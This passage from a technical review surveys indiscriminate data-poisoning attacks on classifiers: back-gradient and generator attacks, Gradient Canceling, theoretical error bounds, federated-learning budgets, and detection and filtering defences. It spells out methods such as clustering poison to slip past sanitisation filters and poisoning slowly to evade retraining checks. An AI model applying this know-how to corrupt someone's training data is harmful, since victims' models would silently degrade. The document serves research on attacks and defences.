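The same calculation works poorly on neural networks for two reasons. First, the equations apply to a model trained to an exact minimum of the loss, but developers normally stop training earlier. Second, they require inverting the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. A network with 450,000 parameters has a Hessian with about 200 billion entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

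Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided both obstacles by studying the training steps themselves. They let the model train for a fixed number of steps, each of the form

w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(t),

where w(t) is the parameters before step t, g(t) is the gradient at that point and η sets the size of the step. After the last step, they calculated how the validation loss depends on the final parameters. They then worked backwards through training. At each step, they calculated how a small change in the poisoned input would have altered the parameters, and added up these effects to get the total effect on the validation loss.

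Storing the parameters from every training step would take too much memory, so Muñoz-González and colleagues reconstructed them by reversing each update, starting from the last. The updates therefore have to be smooth and reversible, but training doesn't have to finish. Most of their tests used between 60 and 200 steps.

The first tests of the attack were on spam filters trained on 100 messages. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error rate rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a small neural network. On MNIST, poisoning less than 6% of the training images almost doubled the error rate of logistic regression, a far larger increase than random label flips caused.

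The same method can also cause a specific error. To make a classifier misclassify 8s as 3s, Muñoz-González and colleagues filled the validation set with 8s labelled "3" and minimised the loss instead of maximising it. Poisoning less than 4% of the training data raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

The attack was much less successful against a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images. Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones showing three different digits, and the network's error barely increased. The same attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it to 2.1%.

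They optimised one poisoned image at a time while holding the others fixed, so the computation needed rises with the number of poisoned images. Small training sets also made the early attacks look stronger. Lu and colleagues later tested this attack and Biggio and colleagues' attack on 1s and 7s with the poisoning budget fixed at 3%, and both became less effective as the training set grew.

### Generating all the poison at once

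Lu and colleagues designed an attack for larger networks and full datasets. They treated the two-level problem as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader acts first and a follower then chooses its best response. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the victim follows by training on it.

Instead of adjusting each poisoned image separately, Lu and colleagues trained a second neural network, a generator, to produce them all. It takes a clean image and its label as input and returns an altered image, which keeps the correct label. The attacker adjusts only the generator's parameters, so the running time doesn't grow with the number of poisoned images. The procedure has three stages:

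1. Train the generator to reproduce its input, so that its first outputs resemble real images. Train the victim's model on clean data.
2. Adjust the generator to raise the validation loss, taking into account how the victim's parameters will respond. Then train the victim's model for 20 steps on clean and poisoned data. Repeat many times.
3. Produce the final poison, train a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data, and measure its accuracy on separate test images.

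Predicting the victim's response again involves the Hessian, but the attacker doesn't have to compute it in full. Lu and colleagues used the conjugate gradient method, which solves the equations by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, at a budget of 3%, with hours of computing time in brackets. "Back-gradient" is Muñoz-González and colleagues' method. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network with 18 layers.

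| Dataset | Victim's model | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 (27) | 2.79 (1.1) |
| MNIST | Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 (239) | 1.50 (15) |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 (2,153) | 1.11 (75) |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | too slow to run | 4.29 (42) |
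| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | too slow to run | 5.54 (162) |

The generator took the convolutional network on MNIST from 99.13% accuracy to 98.02%, and the ResNet-18 from 94.95% to 89.41%, so both models made more than twice as many mistakes as before. The back-gradient attack on the MNIST convolutional network took 90 days of computing and had almost no effect. The generator's attack on the ResNet-18 still took almost a week on eight graphics processors.

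The label flips in this comparison followed a fixed rule that replaced a label y with 10 − y, so an 8 became a 2. This rule leaves every 5 unchanged and gives 0 no valid new label, so a better choice of flips might have done more harm. But even raising the budget for flips to 100% lowered the accuracy of the two MNIST networks by only about 0.1 points each.

The attack depends heavily on predicting the victim's response. In further tests on MNIST, when Lu and colleagues didn't retrain the victim's model during the attack, the three-layer network lost only 0.02 points of accuracy instead of 1.50. They also tried a simpler version in which the attacker maximises the victim's loss on the training data, poison included. This raised the convolutional network's accuracy to 99.55%. In this version, poison can raise the training loss just by being hard to fit, even if it doesn't change the model's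 answers on clean images.

The generator's initial training was important too. Without it, the poisoned images looked unlike the originals and lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.41 points. An attacker who expects the victim to filter the data can also add a limit on detectability to the upper problem, as *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* does.

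The Hessian calculation remains the slowest part of many two-level problems. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, replaced the repeated multiplications with an approximation that treats each layer of the network separately and represents its second derivatives with two small tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million parameters, the full table would have a trillion entries, while the two small ones have a million each. On several two-level problems, this gave a better balance of speed and accuracy than the conjugate gradient method. Liao and colleagues list data poisoning among the uses of two-level optimisation, and their method could reduce the computation needed for attacks like Lu and colleagues'.

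### Poisoning a model the attacker cannot see

All these methods require the victim's model, or at least a copy of its design. An attacker who has neither can solve the two-level problem for a surrogate model instead. The attack transfers if the resulting poison also harms the victim's model.

Lu and colleagues tested this on MNIST with every pairing of their three models. Each row shows the surrogate used to design the poison, and each column shows how much accuracy the victim's model lost, in percentage points.

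| Surrogate | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison designed with the convolutional network harmed all three models. It even did more damage to logistic regression than poison designed for logistic regression, which suggests that the search against the simpler model hadn't found the most harmful poison. Poison designed with the other two surrogates worked poorly against dissimilar models.

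Muñoz-González and colleagues found a different pattern in their earlier experiments. On spam and malware data, poison designed for either of two linear classifiers worked well against the other and noticeably harmed a small neural network, but poison designed for the neural network harmed the linear classifiers much less. On MNIST, poison designed for logistic regression had no effect on a convolutional network, and poison designed for the convolutional network harmed logistic regression no more than random label flips did. The studies used different attacks, models and amounts of data, so they don't establish a general rule for choosing a surrogate.

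In both studies, the attacker had the victim's actual training data and lacked only the model. Someone who places poison on a website would usually have to guess at the rest of the data too. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe this case, but their transfer experiments didn't test it.

### Building data from a harmful gradient

In federated learning, a dishonest participant can send the server any gradient, whereas a data poisoner is limited to gradients that an actual example produces. With CIFAR-10, many harmful gradients may not correspond to any image, because each image has 3,072 colour values, far fewer than most networks have parameters.

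In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) used gradient inversion, a technique that privacy researchers use to reconstruct someone's private training images from the gradients that person sends. They started with a gradient designed to cause harm and adjusted the pixels of their images until the images produced a similar gradient. They prepared new poison for each training step, so they didn't need to solve the two-level problem over a whole training run.

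An obvious aim is to reverse the direction of training, but this is hard to do with little poison. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) predicted that indiscriminate poison would produce large gradients that point opposite to the clean ones. If only 1% of the data is poisoned, the poisoned examples' average gradient must be more than 99 times as large as the clean average to reverse the step. Bouaziz and colleagues tried to build images that would do this, but poisoning 1% of the data with them slowed training only slightly.

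Another target gradient worked much better. The "Little is Enough" attack, designed for dishonest participants in shared training, starts with the average clean gradient and shifts each component by a chosen multiple of that component's standard deviation. Bouaziz and colleagues built images whose gradients imitate this shifted gradient and used them against a small convolutional network learning CIFAR-10. With 1% of each batch poisoned, training broke down in three of four runs. They describe this as the first time data poisoning reduced a neural network to chance-level accuracy.

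This happened with plain gradient descent, in which the size of each step depends directly on the size of the gradient. Many developers instead use Adam, a training algorithm that prevents such abrupt failures by rescaling the gradients. Against Adam, 1% poison lowered the network's best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%. With 20% poison, the best accuracy was still 62.1%, but the network took 22 passes through the data to reach it instead of 4, so the poison mainly wasted the victim's time and computing power.

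The images also didn't have to look natural. When Bouaziz and colleagues required them to stay close to real photographs, the attack became weaker.

These attacks require unusually close access to training. Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker has data similar to the victim's, sees the model's parameters at every step and inserts new images each time. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker has similar access but can only change labels. By contrast, an attacker who puts poison on a web page has to prepare it before training begins and can't adapt it to what the model has learned. Bouaziz and colleagues call their assumptions "impractical" for now, and suggest testing attackers who rely on a surrogate model or can intervene less often.

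Another approach starts with a harmful set of parameters instead of a harmful gradient. Training settles where the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so the attacker looks for poison whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at the chosen parameters. In a later paper, Lu, Kamath and Yu found that some harmful parameters can't be reached unless the amount of poison exceeds a threshold.

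## How much accuracy can a given amount of poison destroy?

The oldest answer comes from learning theory. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows everything the learning algorithm has done so far. Each time the learner draws a training example, there is a probability β that the adversary supplies it instead, with any input and any label. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can then guarantee an error rate below

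β ÷ (1 − β).

If 3% of the examples are malicious, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 0.03/0.97, or about 3.1%. This ratio of malicious to clean examples is the poisoning budget, ε. Equivalently, as *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) states, a learner that must keep its error below e cannot tolerate a malicious share of e/(1+e) or more. For an error rate below 1%, the malicious share must stay below about 0.99%.

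### Why no learner can guarantee less

The proof constructs two cases that have different correct labels but produce the same training data. Suppose a spam filter must learn to classify messages containing the word "invoice", which make up 3% of unpoisoned mail. Either all of them are spam or none are, and the filter can't infer which from the rest of the data. For every 100 unpoisoned messages, the attacker adds three "invoice" messages with the wrong label. The filter now has three such messages labeled "spam" and three labeled "not spam", and it would have the same data if the correct label were the opposite. However it classifies these messages, it will be wrong about 3% of the mail in one of the two cases.

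*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that the limit holds for any number of examples, and proves that the number a learner needs grows rapidly as the malicious share approaches the limit.

The filter could lower its error to 1.5% by tossing a coin for every "invoice" message, since it would then be wrong about half of them in either case. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that no learner can beat this halved limit, and gives an algorithm that comes as close to it as desired. Kearns and Li's figure therefore applies only to classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, as most do.

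Such a classifier can reach the limit by choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. The true rule is wrong only on poisoned examples, which are a share β of the set, so the chosen rule is wrong on at most a share β as well. If the chosen rule's error rate on clean inputs is e, its mistakes on clean examples are a share (1 − β)e of the set. So (1 − β)e is at most β, and e is at most β/(1 − β). This leaves out sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

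In ordinary training, finding the rule with the fewest mistakes usually takes too long, so developers minimise a smooth loss instead. One extreme example can then outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones, which is how a 5% budget raised the error to 15%, and even to 49%, in the worked example with two classes of numbers. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a general method of Kearns and Li's that runs in a reasonable time but tolerates a malicious share of only about log(s)/s, where s is the number of examples needed without poison. If s is 10,000, that share is roughly 0.1%.

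Other models lose much less accuracy than the limit suggests. The proof assumes that some group of inputs is as common as the poison, and that the learner cannot infer the right answer for that group from anything else. Real data may contain no such group. For example, a filter that has learned what spam generally looks like can often classify "invoice" messages correctly despite a few wrong labels. A particular model's loss can therefore be above or below 3.1%.

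### Editing a model and poisoning it

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) compared their earlier generator attack with a stronger attack that edits a trained model's parameters directly, without poison. With a 3% poisoning budget, the generator attack changed a convolutional network's parameters by 74% relative to their original size but lowered its accuracy on MNIST by only 1.11 points. Editing the parameters directly lowered the accuracy from 99% to 73% with a change of 50%.

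This gap arose partly because the generator's poison was badly designed and partly because a small amount of poison cannot produce the most harmful parameters.

The poison can make training settle at a chosen set of parameters w only if its gradients cancel the clean ones:

g(clean) + ε × g(poison) = 0,

where g(clean) and g(poison) are the average gradients of the clean and the poisoned examples at w. Whether the attacker can achieve this with a small budget depends on how large a gradient a single example can have, and so on the victim's loss.

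### The threshold for logistic regression

Take logistic regression with two classes, labeled +1 and −1. The model multiplies each entry of an input x by the matching parameter and adds up the results, which gives the inner product w · x. Multiplying this by the label gives the margin, m. It is positive when the model is right, and larger when the model is more confident. The gradient for one example is −yx/(1 + eᵐ), where y is the label, and its inner product with w is

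−m ÷ (1 + eᵐ).

When the model is confidently wrong about an example, m is very negative and this quantity can be as large as the attacker likes. But its minimum is about −0.28, which it reaches when m is about 1.28 and the model gives the example's label a probability of 78%.

Now suppose that w · g(clean) is positive. Training on the clean data would then shrink the harmful parameters, because the model is too confident given how often it is wrong. The poison has to supply a negative inner product to cancel this, and each poisoned example supplies at most 0.28 per unit of budget. The attacker therefore needs

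ε ≥ (w · g(clean)) ÷ 0.28.

An inner product of 0.028 requires a budget of at least 10%, and one of 0.28 requires as many poisoned examples as clean ones. No poison produces w on a budget below the threshold, however extreme its inputs, but suitable poison exists above it if the attacker can choose inputs without restriction. If the inner product is negative, any positive budget is enough.

Lu and colleagues checked this on 200 points in two dimensions, with target parameters that misclassified every point. The attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%, but only when the budget reached the threshold.

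Least-squares regression has no such threshold. Its loss for one example is ½(w · x − y)², where y is now a number to predict, and the gradient is (w · x − y)x. An attacker who can choose x and y freely can give this gradient any size and direction, so any positive budget is enough in principle. The worked example had the same weakness, since a single false example at 808 would have moved the first class's mean as far as the ten at 88 did.

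When Lu and colleagues attacked least-squares regression on synthetic data, they always reached their target, but the fewer poisoned points they used, the farther those points had to be from the real ones. In practice, the victim may not accept such distant points.

### What the threshold does not limit

The threshold applies to one exact set of parameters, and other parameters that make the same mistakes may take less poison to produce. One of Lu and colleagues' examples has three training points on a line, with positive points at −1 and 1 and a negative point at 0. Logistic regression trained on these clean points alone gives every point a two-thirds probability of being positive, so it gets the middle one wrong. A model that gives every point a probability of 80% has the same accuracy, but producing it takes two poisoned examples in addition to the three clean ones.

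An attacker can exploit this by aiming for a less confident model. For logistic regression on MNIST, Lu and colleagues halved all the target parameters, which left the target's accuracy unchanged but lowered its threshold from 115% to 54%. With a 3% budget, the accuracy lost to the poison rose from about 23 points to 44. Proving that a budget can't cause a certain loss of accuracy requires ruling out every set of parameters that would lose that much.

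### Gradient Canceling

Lu and colleagues turned the condition for zero gradient into an attack called Gradient Canceling, which refines an earlier method of Koh and colleagues:

1. Train a model on clean data, then edit its parameters until it performs badly. The edited parameters are the target.
2. Calculate the average gradient of the clean data at the target.
3. Copy some clean images and adjust their pixels to bring g(clean) + ε × g(poison) as close to zero as possible. Keep the labels.
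4. Train a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data, and measure its accuracy on test images.

The target stays fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to keep retraining the victim's model during the search, as the generator attack did.

The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points. "Target" is the accuracy lost by editing the parameters directly. TinyImageNet is a set of 100,000 small photographs, and ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

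| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Target | Threshold | 3% budget | 10% budget | 100% budget | Generator, 3% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 71 | 115% | 23 | 64 | 67 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 20 | 248% | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 25 | 98% | 9.6 | 20 | 24 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 22 | 129% | 14 | 16 | 18 | 5.5 |
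| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 25 | 108% | 13 | 16 | 20 | 4.4 |

With a 3% budget, Gradient Canceling did two to nine times as much damage as the generator, so neural networks had seemed robust in earlier experiments in large part because the attacks were weak. The accuracy of logistic regression fell by almost eight times as many percentage points as the poison budget.

A 3% budget is far below every threshold in the table, so the poison could not be expected to reproduce the target. It still moved the model partway toward it and did considerable harm. When Lu and colleagues raised the budget to the threshold, the loss came within two points of the target's in all five cases.

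These thresholds are only estimates from the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues preferred because it predicted the results better. The minimum they proved for ten classes is only about a quarter as high, and in a neural network, even a budget above the minimum may not be enough.

Extra poison did less and less damage. The ResNet-18 lost 14 points with a 3% budget and only 18 with a budget 33 times larger. The choice of target partly explains this, since the target was only 22 points worse than the clean model. A worse target might have allowed more damage, but it would also have had a higher threshold.

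The attacker in these experiments knew the victim's training data and the design of its model. The poisoned images could have pixel values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to the range of the clean images, the accuracy loss on MNIST at a 3% budget fell from about 23 points to 11 for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. It made almost no difference whether the poisoned images replaced clean ones or were added to them.

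### Why some tasks are more fragile than others

The same amount of poison can have very different effects on the same kind of model. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks against linear classifiers. On any one dataset, the attacks mostly did similar damage, but the damage varied widely between datasets. The table shows the effect of the strongest attack on a linear support vector machine with a 3% poisoning budget.

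| Task | Error before attack | Rise in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Income from census data | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Spam in the Enron e-mails | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns describe the scores that the clean model gives to inputs before it assigns them to classes. Separation is the distance between the two classes' average scores, and spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. The permitted range is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that the attacker's inputs could receive.

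Poison does less damage when the classes are far apart and each has a small spread, because few inputs then lie near the boundary and moving it a little changes few answers. If both classes in the worked example had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, the ten false examples at 88 would have raised the error to 8% rather than 15%.

The permitted range matters because it limits how much a poisoned example can distort training. Suya and colleagues proved that

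error after poisoning ≤ clean model's average loss + ε × largest loss of a permitted example.

The poisoned model minimises the total loss on clean and poisoned data, so its total can't be higher than the clean model's total on the same data. Each wrong answer adds at least 1 to a support vector machine's total loss, so the error rate can't exceed the average loss. The largest loss of a permitted example is at most about 1 plus the range. If the clean model's average loss is 0.05, the range is 5 and the poison amounts to 3% of the clean data, the error after poisoning is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 6, or 23%. With a range of 50, the formula gives 158%, so it offers no protection. Spam filters may be so easy to poison partly because a sender can repeat a word many times in an e-mail, whereas a pixel has a maximum brightness.

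A model with a low error rate before the attack can still be vulnerable. Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron messages closest to the decision boundary, which lowered the initial error to 0.2%, but poison still raised the error by 33 percentage points. The income classifier was wrong more than a fifth of the time before the attack, and poison hardly raised its error.

Suya and colleagues note that these comparisons show only a correlation, but they have two reasons to suspect a causal link. They calculated the exact effect of the best possible attack for a simple case with normally distributed classes, and it depended on the same three factors. And when they gradually changed one of the factors for the digits 1 and 7, the damage changed gradually too.

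### Does a larger training set help?

A larger training set forces the attacker to supply more examples to reach the same budget, but it may not reduce the damage if the attacker does reach it. Kearns and Li's limit doesn't depend on the number of examples. Suya and colleagues also proved that, for suitably regular losses, the damage from the best possible attack approaches a fixed value as the clean dataset grows, and that this value depends on the task and the budget. The damage can exceed this value on a small dataset because a few unlucky examples have more influence, which fits the earlier finding that some attacks on MNIST became weaker on larger training sets.

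Under the related Lethal Dose Conjecture, which concerns targeted attacks, a dataset of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n, where n is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner would need to get the targeted input right. If N is 50,000 and n is 500, the dataset can tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned examples. Doubling the dataset would double that number without changing the tolerable share, while a task that is easier to learn would tolerate a larger share. Suya and colleagues think the conjecture can greatly overestimate the power of an indiscriminate attacker who can only add examples. It is also hard to apply because n is usually unknown.

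### Reusing a feature extractor

Many developers download a feature extractor, a network that turns an image into a list of a few hundred or thousand numbers, and train only a linear layer on top of it. How vulnerable this layer is to poisoning depends on how well the features separate the classes.

Suya and colleagues tested this with photographs of trucks and ships. With better feature extractors, the distance between the two classes grew relative to both their spread and the range permitted for poisoned features, and the same amount of poison did less damage. The correlation between each of these ratios and the rise in error was −0.98. However, they kept the poisoned features within the range of the clean ones, so the attacker couldn't use more extreme features to make up for the better separation.

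*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction in some tests. The victim trained a linear layer on CIFAR-10, using a feature extractor that the attacker could not alter. The extractor had learned either from the same images without their labels or, in the transfer learning setting, from ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with 1,500 poisoned images (a 3% budget).

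| Attack | Same images (clean accuracy 89.71%) | Transfer from ImageNet (clean accuracy 93.03%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned features inserted directly | 36.6 | 43.0 |
| Gradient Canceling, any pixel values | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Gradient Canceling, images kept close to real ones | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Feature matching | 6.3 | 21.5 |

The first row describes an attacker who can insert features directly, without finding images that produce them. This is unrealistic, but it shows how fragile the linear layer is. With unrestricted pixels, Gradient Canceling did almost as much damage, but its images looked like noise and had pixel values about 100 times the normal size, or 290 times for transfer learning. When the images had to resemble real photographs, the damage fell by about nine tenths.

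Feature matching is an attempt to get around this problem. The attacker first works out a set of harmful features, then looks for images that produce similar features while staying close to real photographs. In the transfer setting, it produced 1,500 images that lowered the victim's accuracy by 21.5 points, but 181 of them had abnormally large pixel values. When Lu and colleagues removed those 181, about an eighth of the total, the drop shrank to 7.2 points.

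Transfer learning was more fragile in every comparison, even though its clean accuracy was higher. Lu and colleagues suggest that the change from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 may be the reason. A more accurate extractor, using a newer type of network called a vision transformer, was still vulnerable. Its clean accuracy was 98.9%, but feature matching lowered that by 6.3 points even after Lu and colleagues had removed the abnormal images.

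### Training shared among many devices

In federated learning, an attacker's budget is usually measured as a share of devices rather than examples. In each round, the server picks a few devices and averages their updates. A data poisoner alters only the data on the compromised devices, while a model poisoner also controls their training software and can send any update.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (*Back to the Drawing Board*, 2021) objected that earlier researchers had commonly given the attacker 20% or more of the devices. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. At the paper's estimate of $25 per phone, that would cost more than $6 billion. Drawing on surveys and discussions with experts, the researchers put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model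 poisoning. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which uses federated learning in its products.

They then tested attacks of this size against a server that simply averages the updates. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning lowered the accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning lowered it to 82.9%. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, data poisoning lowered it only from 85.4% to 85.3%, but model poisoning lowered it to 76.4%. The CIFAR-10 test gave the data poisoner a large advantage, since each compromised device trained on 50,000 poisoned images, while an honest one had about 50 images.

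The losses are small mainly because the server rarely picks a compromised device. If it picks 50 devices per round and 0.1% of all devices are compromised, about 95% of rounds include none of them. But a model poisoner may need to be picked only once. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a single huge update can ruin a model if the server doesn't limit the size of updates. They scored each model by the highest accuracy it reached, so a model that was ruined late in training could still get a good score. Their conclusion that plain averaging is highly robust therefore assumes that the server detects the collapse and goes back to an earlier version.

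The evidence that poisoning does little damage is stronger for servers that limit the size of each update. With that limit, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of devices were compromised.

When only a few organisations take part, each one makes up a larger share of the participants, so one dishonest hospital out of 50 is 2%. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning ineffective in this setting too. They didn't test model poisoning there, arguing that contracts, professional security and the risk of prosecution make it unlikely.

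*XFED* (2026) accepts that a successful attack typically requires about 20% of the devices but argues that an attacker could get them. Malware, a common software flaw or a tampered update could compromise many devices, and the compromised devices wouldn't have to communicate with one another in the attack the paper proposes. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already considered such networks of hijacked devices and pointed out that the attacker would have to avoid detection for a long time and keep up with changes to the app. They added that the attacker could make money more directly from stolen passwords, bank fraud or ransomware. Past malware campaigns make a large infection plausible, but they don't explain why someone would use one to make a keyboard's predictions worse.

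The table brings together some of the losses measured in these studies.

| Task | Model | Budget | Accuracy lost (points) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | Linear support vector machine | 3% | 2.4 | Suya and colleagues |
| Enron spam | Linear support vector machine | 3% | 31.9 | Suya and colleagues |
| MNIST, all digits | Logistic regression | 3% | 23, or 11 with normal pixel values | Lu and colleagues (2023) |
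| MNIST, all digits | Convolutional network | 3% | 9.6, or 5.9 with normal pixel values | Lu and colleagues (2023) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 3% | 14 | Lu and colleagues (2023) |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear layer on ImageNet features | 3% | 39, or 4.4 with images close to real ones | Lu and colleagues (2024) |
| CIFAR-10, federated | Shared model, plain averaging | 0.1% of devices, data poisoning | 1.5 | Shejwalkar and colleagues |

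## Can the victim notice and repair the damage?

If an indiscriminate attack raises a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%, the filter gets 240 of 1,000 test messages wrong instead of 30. The victim will notice a loss this large if they have test examples that the attacker couldn't influence and a trusted earlier result to compare with. Smaller losses can look like ordinary variation.

### When an accuracy test misses the attack

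Many developers have no separate trusted test set. Cinà and colleagues describe a common procedure in which a developer collects data from outside, sometimes with labels from a vendor, and then splits the collection into a training set and a test set. Poison in the collection ends up in both. If poisoned examples make up a share p of the test set, then

measured error = (1 − p) × error on clean examples + p × error on poisoned examples.

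An attacker who poisons a small share of the data cannot hide a large loss of accuracy, even if the victim's test data contains the same share of poison. If 3% of the test mail is poisoned, a spam filter that misclassifies 24% of clean mail will still show an error of at least 23%.

Contamination can still mislead a victim who has to choose between two models. Suppose the "invoice" messages from the earlier example, which make up 3% of clean mail, are all spam. For every 1,000 clean messages, the attacker adds 40 "invoice" messages labeled "not spam", and the filter learns to let such messages through. It now gets 3% of clean mail wrong, and on a test set with the same mixture it gets 30 of 1,040 messages wrong, or 2.9%. A filter that correctly blocked every "invoice" message would appear to get the 40 poisoned ones wrong, or 3.8%, so the victim would keep the poisoned filter.

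An attacker who controls the source of the labels can hide the damage completely. If a vendor labels every "invoice" message "not spam" in both the training and test sets, the measured error on these messages is zero.

The victim also needs to know what error rate to expect. Some models trained on clean data are wrong more than a fifth of the time, as Suya and colleagues' income classifier was. A developer who trains a first model for a new task and sees a 24% error rate may conclude that the task is hard. An earlier model is a useful comparison only if its training data were clean.

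Random variation in test results can hide a small drop in overall accuracy, just as it can hide an attack on a subgroup. Suppose a filter normally misclassifies 3% of messages. Even a victim who knows that rate exactly would need to test the filter on about 10,000 trusted messages before a rise of half a percentage point amounted to three standard deviations.

An attacker can exploit this by poisoning slowly. Suppose the victim retrains every week and rejects any new filter whose error rate is more than one percentage point higher than the last one's. If the attacker adds half a point of error each week, most of the new filters will pass, and after 26 weeks the error rate will have risen from 3% to 16%. Comparing every filter with the original would reveal a rise of 1.5 points after three weeks. But spam changes, so an old test set gradually stops representing current mail, and even a clean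 new filter may do worse on it. The victim therefore has to keep adding trusted examples to the test set. Slow poisoning also has drawbacks for the attacker, because the damage stays small for weeks and each retraining gives the victim another chance to discover the attack.

Even when the test clearly shows that the model got worse, the victim still has to find the 124 bad messages among some 4,000 good ones.

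### Filtering the data before training

Data sanitisation is meant to remove the poison before it does any harm. The victim scores each training example by how unusual it is and discards the highest-scoring ones. Koh and colleagues tested five such filters, each of which discarded 5% of the examples in each class.

| Filter | Discards the examples that | How a tight cluster of poison can pass |
|---|---|---|
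| Distance to centre | lie farthest from the average of their class | The cluster pulls the average towards itself |
| Slab | lie farthest from that average along the line joining the two classes' averages | The cluster shifts and rotates the line |
| Nearest neighbours | lie farthest from their k-th nearest neighbour | Each poisoned example has its own copies for neighbours |
| Training loss | a model trained on all the data fits worst | The model adapts to the copies until it fits them well |
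| Low-rank structure | depart most from the few directions in which the data mainly vary | The cluster makes its own direction one of the main ones |

The low-rank filter relies on the features of real data tending to vary together. In pictures of digits, for example, neighbouring pixels are usually dark or light together, so a few hundred pixels typically vary in only a few ways. The filter finds these main patterns of variation using singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, and measures how much of each example they leave unexplained.

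In the earlier worked example, the ten false examples at 88 defeat the nearest-neighbour filter by clustering. Each is at a distance of zero from the other nine, so if k is 5, they get the lowest possible score and the filter discards genuine examples instead. The distance filter does recognise them as extreme, but a victim who doesn't know how much poison there is can't know how much to discard. Discarding 5% of the class of 110 removes only five of the ten. The other five move the split to about 7.1, and the error is still 3.7%, about six times its normal level.

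### Poison designed to pass the filters

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, attacks that ignored the filters mostly failed. When the researchers designed attacks to get past the filters, adding 3% poisoned data raised test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative.

Koh and colleagues' attacks place the poisoned examples close together, which helps them look normal and makes the search for harmful poison much smaller. The Enron training set has 4,137 messages, so a 3% attack adds 124. The classifier uses counts of 5,166 different words, so optimising each poisoned message separately would mean choosing about 640,000 word counts. Koh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, two distinct messages are enough, one in each class, and the rest can be copies of them.

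The reason is easiest to see for a support vector machine. Its loss for an example with margin m is 1 − m if m is below 1, and zero otherwise. An example x with the label +1 therefore contributes −x to the gradient if its margin is below 1, and nothing if its margin is above 1. If twenty poisoned examples in this class all have margins below 1, the attacker can replace them with twenty copies of their average. The average also has a margin below 1, so the sum of the gradients stays the same and training produces the same model.

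The theorem requires the following conditions:

- The victim trains a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression.
- The filter's rule is fixed, so the poison can't change which examples it permits.
- Within each class, the permitted inputs form a convex set, which means that any point between two permitted inputs is also permitted. Otherwise, the filter might discard the average.
- The attacker can use fractional numbers of copies.

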